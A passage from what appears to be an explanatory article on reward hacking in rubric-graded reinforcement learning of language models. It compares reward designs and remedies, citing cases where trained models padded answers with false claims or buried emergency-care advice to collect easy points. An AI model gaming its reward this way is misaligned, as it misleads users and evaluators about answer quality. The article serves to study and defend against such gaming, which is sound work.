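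The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% depended on the answer being correct or leaving something out. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share they met for correctness and omission fell slightly. Answers became longer and contained more false claims.

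The better evaluator roughly halved the overall loss of quality on medical questions and reduced it even more on science questions, but it couldn't penalise faults that the rubric didn't mention. The 78.4% may overstate the problem, because when judging without a rubric, the panel had to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Each result comes from a single training run.

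### Are single scores harder to game?

In their survey, Chen and colleagues argue that single-score rewards are structurally inadequate. They cite evidence that such rewards don't reliably separate excellent answers from good ones, which leads models to learn superficial patterns. They also cite a proof that any finite, fixed set of criteria will completely miss some possible definition of quality, but that proof applies to a checklist at least as much as to a single score.

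The most direct comparison, in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, favours the single score. The researchers several times trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions with the same criteria, changing only how they converted the judge's verdicts into a reward. They measured coverage with HealthBench's detailed rubrics, and appropriateness with separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether the answer clearly tells the user to seek emergency care.

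| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Separate verdicts, weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Whole rubric, one score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Groups of criteria; each group counts only if every criterion in it passes | 33.8 | 34.9 |

With the weighted sum, the model could make up for missing the most important advice by adding easy points. In one case, it put the instruction to call an ambulance more than 2,000 characters into its answer. Using the single score instead reduced the loss of appropriateness by nearly 40%, but the model still did much worse on this measure than before training. Halving the permitted answer length barely helped, so length alone doesn't explain the difference.

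The single score also did better on dialogue, but on science questions it recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness. On writing tasks, even the weighted sum improved appropriateness. The conclusion can also depend on the judge. When two judges compared science answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model's answer in 1.2% of pairs, while GPT-5.6 Luna chose it in 90.3%.

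A model can game a single score too. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write short stories, and a judge gave each story one score against a fixed rubric. The reward rose almost to its maximum, but the model's win rate against the original model's stories stopped improving at around 55–65%.

Their alternative compares stories in pairs on one criterion at a time and rewards each story for the share of others it beats. It adds a new criterion every 100 steps and gives it half the weight. The method reached a win rate of 73.9% and kept improving for more than 1,000 steps. Because it changed both the comparisons and the timing of the criteria, the result doesn't show that splitting the reward into separate criteria was enough on its own to make it harder to game.

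In medicine, a single score based on the full rubric was harder to game than a sum of separate verdicts. The comparison did not include single scores given without a rubric, so the finding doesn't extend to them. Such scores gave worse results in Gunjal's experiments.

### Remedies

Yu and colleagues made separate criteria more robust while training a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions about images. Where a criterion has a definite answer, such as a number or a time, a language model only copies the value from the response, and ordinary code compares it with the correct one. The language model doesn't receive the correct value, so it can't mistakenly report it as the response's. The same language model judges the other criteria using a written reference. It works from text alone in both cases, because a model given the image might work out the answer and credit the response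 for it.

The researchers tested these precautions on the unusual answers described earlier.

| Evaluator | Accuracy on ordinary answers | Wrong credit: no final answer | Wrong credit: plausible but wrong | Wrong credit: designed to fool it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All precautions | 95.0% | 11.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Sees the image | 94.9% | 14.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| Sees the correct value | 94.6% | 15.7% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
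| No check by code | 95.3% | 15.1% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

Accuracy on ordinary answers barely changed, so a standard test would not have shown the benefit. The differences matter more in training than in monitoring because a model can repeat any answer that the evaluator scores too highly.

The method gives no reward to an answer that fails an essential criterion, even if it does well on the others. It also stretches scores that are close together within a group of answers. For example, if the cut-off is 0.5 and a group's scores on one criterion run from 0.91 to 0.99, the method spreads them out between 0.5 and 1. Stretching helps with graded scores, but it can't separate answers that have the same yes/no verdicts.

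Across three sets of training data, the full method scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher on 15 benchmarks than training that checked only the final answer. The researchers chose the best checkpoint for each method using the same benchmarks, which probably raised both sets of scores. The comparison also doesn't show how much each change contributed.

Scoring can also subtract points for incorrect content. *ConRub-Med* compared a three-level version that does this with yes/no scoring. Yes/no scoring produced higher rewards, but the model trained with the three-level version did better on medical tests (51.5 against 49.3) and wrote shorter answers.

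A team can also vary the criteria during training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) randomly left out about 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every step, using the same selection for all answers in a group. When they left out about 50% with an 8-billion-parameter model, the average score from a stronger judge late in training rose from 28.2 to 30.1 on medical questions and from 50.4 to 57.4 on science questions.

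Stopping earlier would have worked better still. Without dropout, the same models had peaked at 31.2 and 67.5 before getting worse. The training judge's score kept rising, so it couldn't be used to decide when to stop. Yang and colleagues could see the peak only because they also checked the model every 20 steps with a stronger judge, which cost about 20 times as much.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a way to locate the peak without a stronger judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. In all four main runs, this likelihood and the panel's score peaked within 100 steps of each other. However, it can't be used to detect faults that the rubric leaves out. The shop should therefore also have staff compare new replies with the original assistant's, without looking at the checklist, and stop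 training when they begin to prefer the original replies.
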